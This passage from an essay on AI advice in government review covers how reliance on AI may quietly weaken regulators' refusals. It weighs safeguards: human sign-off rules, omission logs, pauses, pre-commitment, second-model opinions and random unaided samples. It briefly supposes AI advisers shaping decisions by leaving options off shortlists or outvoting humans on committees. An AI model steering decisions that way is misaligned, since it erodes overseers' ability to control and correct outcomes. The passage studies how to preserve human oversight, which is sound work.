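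On this view, the first premise covers only the harms that vetoes prevented, not those they caused. If AI advice leads officials to refuse less often, that could be an improvement, and it certainly would be where a refusal only protects an established business or delays a useful medicine.

The main reply is that it matters how a veto disappears. When a legislature abolishes a veto, it has to specify which one, opponents of the change can argue against it, and voters can punish a bad choice. In 2025 California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its environmental review law, which opponents of housing projects had often used to sue developers. Other projects still need a review, and the legislature can restore the old rule if the change goes badly.

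When a veto weakens because reviewers rely on AI, no one makes such a choice. Reviews would weaken most where staff have the least time or the AI's drafts are most convincing, and those may be the reviews that matter most. Companies would still file half a million pages and patients would still wait, but the review would protect patients less. Critics of vetocracy have no reason to want that.

Governments can speed up decisions openly, as California's law and the FDA's faster reviews after 1992 show. Critics might answer that open reform is often impossible, because the people who hold vetoes can also block attempts to remove them, so vetoes may only ever be lost quietly. This is a fair point about American politics, and some vetoes probably wouldn't be missed. But a quiet loss makes it harder to learn from the result. If nobody knows that reviewers stopped reading the documents in a particular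 year, nobody can check whether more harmful products got through afterwards.

AI could even add vetoes in housing, where vetocracy's critics see the greatest need for fewer. Tools like Objector make it cheaper for neighbours to fight new homes, so housing might become harder to approve. Medical devices might become easier to approve, because AI-drafted reviews make it easier to overlook a flaw. English planning records offer one way to check the prediction about housing. Councils publish their decisions and often the comments they receive, so a researcher could see whether refusals rose faster in places where AI-written objections became common.

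## Ways to keep refusal possible

Governments and companies can take several steps to stop a review from weakening unnoticed. The most common is to require a person's approval for anything an AI system recommends.

### Human sign-off

Sign-off is meant to prevent decisions that no person has made. In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies in *Memo 25-21* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight, invite feedback and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. An employee who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies had until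 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

An agency can avoid these duties by arguing that a person makes the final decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security did this with towers that detect people near the border and alert agents. The department said the AI "merely alerts", but Froude, an analyst at the campaigning legal group Democracy Forward, replies that the alerts determine where armed agents go. The memo supports her on one point, because it allows AI to count as high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

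The same argument could exempt an AI adviser at a drug regulator, where a person always signs the decision. The memo's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact includes patient diagnosis and hiring, but not drug approval, scoring bids or writing rules. Even a listed use can be treated as not high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026).

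Agencies have complied unevenly. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline for managing AI risk. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed its entries for 90 high-impact systems. The Energy Department had relabelled two systems as not high-impact, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never listed any. The health department, which oversees the FDA's Elsa, and the transportation department, which oversees the plan to write rules with Gemini, had posted no update. The health department had earlier listed about 450 uses of AI. The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026) reports that the department classed most of them as not high-impact, or presumed them high-impact and then downgraded them.

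Agencies can also waive the rules if they give written reasons. Homeland Security's new AI directive lets one official waive any of its requirements, even its bans on particular uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person in charge can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*). The design should also help that person "remain aware" of automation bias. The article requires two people to separately confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or bodies, with exceptions for policing and border control.

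Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The list names areas such as hiring, welfare benefits and border control, but not the review of new products, so an adviser like Elsa would probably fall outside it.

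Research gives several reasons why a required human check can fail. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people to monitor a machine, the job they are worst at. It also cites Ben Green's 2022 argument that policies requiring humans to oversee government algorithms work as rubber stamps. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that advice can change how much weight a person gives each piece of evidence, even if that person remains responsible for the decision.

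People do not always follow a computer's advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who see a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. In one experiment, judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, though they would have reached some of those decisions anyway. Other studies found that judges often overrode the tool and that some outperformed it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The only errors in that experiment's advice were wrong answers, but a reviewer of new products also has to notice what the advice leaves out.

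Whether sign-off works therefore depends on overseers' training, incentives and time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers train on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not hurt their careers when managers measure output. These measures are sensible but take staff time. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, used that word after staff cuts. He would restrict what AI agents can access and monitor them continuously. That may be enough for some IT work, but restricting access does not help anyone decide whether a drug trial was long enough.

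### Records

A signature does not show what information the signer saw, so Niu, who described the Chancellor Trap, wants AI systems to record what they leave out as well as what they use. For each important decision, the system would save three lists: the material it gave to the language model, the documents it found but rejected, and the passages it cut for length. It would give a standard reason for each rejected document, such as "too old" or "duplicate". Basic details like date and type would often be enough, so the agency would not have to release confidential text.

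With such a log, investigators could have found the letter about thalidomide and nerve damage on the list of rejected documents, perhaps marked "not a clinical trial". A legislature could check thousands of cases to see whether the system regularly rejects letters from doctors. The log would not help if the journal was missing from the collection the system searched.

The agency also needs to keep the AI's drafts and the changes people made to them, to help settle disputes like the Trax lawsuit. In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, Smalley proposes testing whether an agency could, without warning, produce a record of what happened in a decision made six months earlier, explain the decision, and offer a way to challenge it. He thinks most organisations could not. Smalley works for Seekr, a defence AI company, and may benefit if agencies want systems that can do this.

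Storing logs of AI advice costs little compared with the staff time needed to read them, but the logs can contain trade secrets from bids and trial data. Officials who expect lawyers to request every draft may also turn to chatbots that leave no official record. There is little evidence on whether logging improves decisions. Logs mainly help people find out afterwards what went wrong, and those people still need a court, an auditor or a committee with the power to act on the findings.

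### Pauses and counter-arguments

To stop officials from simply signing the AI's draft, Niu recommends deliberately slowing approval in ways that auditors can verify. In a high-stakes case, the software would block approval until the official had asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down reasons. The system would also have to produce a case against its own draft, and the official would record how she resolved the disagreement.

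Niu also wants a safety team that can block a release and does not report to the people in charge of delivering the product. The team would record what it delayed or refused, so that outsiders could see whether it ever uses its power. Niu doubts that companies under competitive pressure will slow down voluntarily, and would rely on regulation and the terms of government contracts.

Critics can object that such measures bring back the delay without bringing back the judgment. A reviewer who has to wait ten days can work on other files and then sign. She can ask the AI to write her reasons, and even if she writes them herself, she may repeat its arguments, as most experts in the farming experiment did. Meanwhile, a ten-day pause on a drug that would prevent 1,000 deaths a year costs about 27 lives:

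1,000 × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 27

The objection is strong against pauses and written reasons but weaker against a required counter-argument, which can give the reviewer information she did not have. But if the same AI system writes both the draft and the criticism, it may miss the same flaw twice.

A regulator could settle much of this by experiment. It could plant known flaws in old applications, apply the extra steps to a random half of them, and see whether reviewers caught more flaws in that half. Airport security similarly inserts false images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags. The regulator should drop any pause that did not help reviewers find more flaws.

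### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers can also form their own view before consulting an AI. Benjamin Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it produces.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes making people think before they accept an AI's advice as the best-studied remedy of its kind. The main evidence is a 2021 experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to choose substitute ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Designs that made people think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's advice, reduced over-reliance. But people preferred the designs that did not do this, and trusted them more. An agency that lets its staff choose software by popularity will therefore probably get software that encourages them to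 defer to the AI.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people reject it when it is right. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of animals with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, but a regulator's files take much more time to read than an X-ray. A reviewer who read 300 pages before opening the AI's summary would lose most of the time it was supposed to save.

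In a version that takes less work, the reviewer would write down what she would need to see before approving the product and what would make her refuse it. Her note would settle in advance what to measure and how. The agent influenced those choices most in the farming experiment.

A regulator could also get a second opinion from a different developer's AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, though its aim is to prevent a small group from using one company's models to seize power. The regulator should give the second system the original documents, because it cannot detect what the first system's summary omits if it reads only that summary. Models from different companies still share many errors, and each false alarm takes time to check. The experiments on shared errors used test questions, so they do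 not show how much a second adviser would help a real reviewer.

### A 5 per cent sample

An agency can also test how much AI advice changes decisions by having people decide a random share of cases without it. The effect is otherwise hard to see.

Suppose a regulator decides 1,000 applications a year with AI help. It picks 50 at random, and a second team reviews them without AI and without knowing what the first team decided. If AI cuts a review from 100 hours to 80, as in the earlier example, it saves 20,000 hours a year. The extra reviews take 5,000:

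50 × 100 = 5,000

The regulator therefore gives up a quarter of the saving. If it has 50 reviewers, each can do one full review a year without AI, which gives them a little practice.

Suppose the two teams disagree on six of the 50 applications, or 12 per cent. The best estimate for the whole year is 120 disagreements, but the sample is small, and the true figure could be between about 50 and 240. Two unaided teams would also disagree sometimes, so the regulator should have some applications reviewed twice without AI for comparison. It can then reopen the disputed cases and check what each team read. If the unaided team refused five of the six products and the AI-assisted team approved them, the advice may be making refusal less likely.

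The sample is much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers approve five products a year with a serious flaw that an unaided team would always catch. The chance that the sample includes none of them is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

On average, the sample would catch one such product every four years, while 19 others went on sale.

| Flawed approvals a year | Chance that the sample contains none |
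|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | Under 1% |

A sample without errors therefore provides only weak reassurance. Finding no errors in 50 applications is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent, or 60 products a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the five flawed products, the regulator would have to review about 450 applications without AI. That would take 45,000 hours, more than twice the time the AI saves.

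Combining several years of results gives a better estimate of how often the advice changes decisions, but only if the AI system stays the same, and the FDA changed the model behind Elsa within a year. Planted errors are more useful for rare flaws, because the regulator knows how many there are and does not have to wait for them to turn up. The regulator could also review every product in certain categories, such as drugs for pregnant women, without AI. People should choose those categories in advance, because an AI system selecting products for this review would leave out any whose risk it underestimated.

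### Whether an office could work without AI

All these measures need people who can do the work. Moon and Boudreaux, who modelled the loss of human influence through decisive coalitions, recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. In the committee of three humans and two AI systems described earlier, the AI systems needed only one human vote to win. A rule requiring at least two human votes for any approval would make it harder for the AI systems to outvote the humans. But it would not stop an AI adviser from leaving options off the shortlist, and people could meet the minimum by signing papers they have not read.

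They also want organisations to track who belongs to decisive coalitions over the years. This is easy for a formal committee, since the agency knows who has a vote. It is much harder where one official signs and influence depends on who wrote the draft. A random sample could help there by showing how often the advice changes the decision. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making, but no published trial has tested either the minimum levels or the tracking.

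Finally, they recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A regulator could switch off AI tools in some teams for two weeks, give those teams ordinary applications with a few planted flaws, and compare the results with those from earlier years. In 2013 the FAA encouraged a milder form of this practice in aviation, in which airlines let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow so that they keep their skills.

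Such a test would delay some products, and an agency that had lost a fifth of its reviewers might fail it even if nobody's skills had declined. The agency should therefore record how many applications each reviewer finishes and how many planted flaws they find. If reviewers find the flaws but cannot keep up with the applications, the agency needs more staff. If they miss flaws they used to catch, they need more practice without AI.
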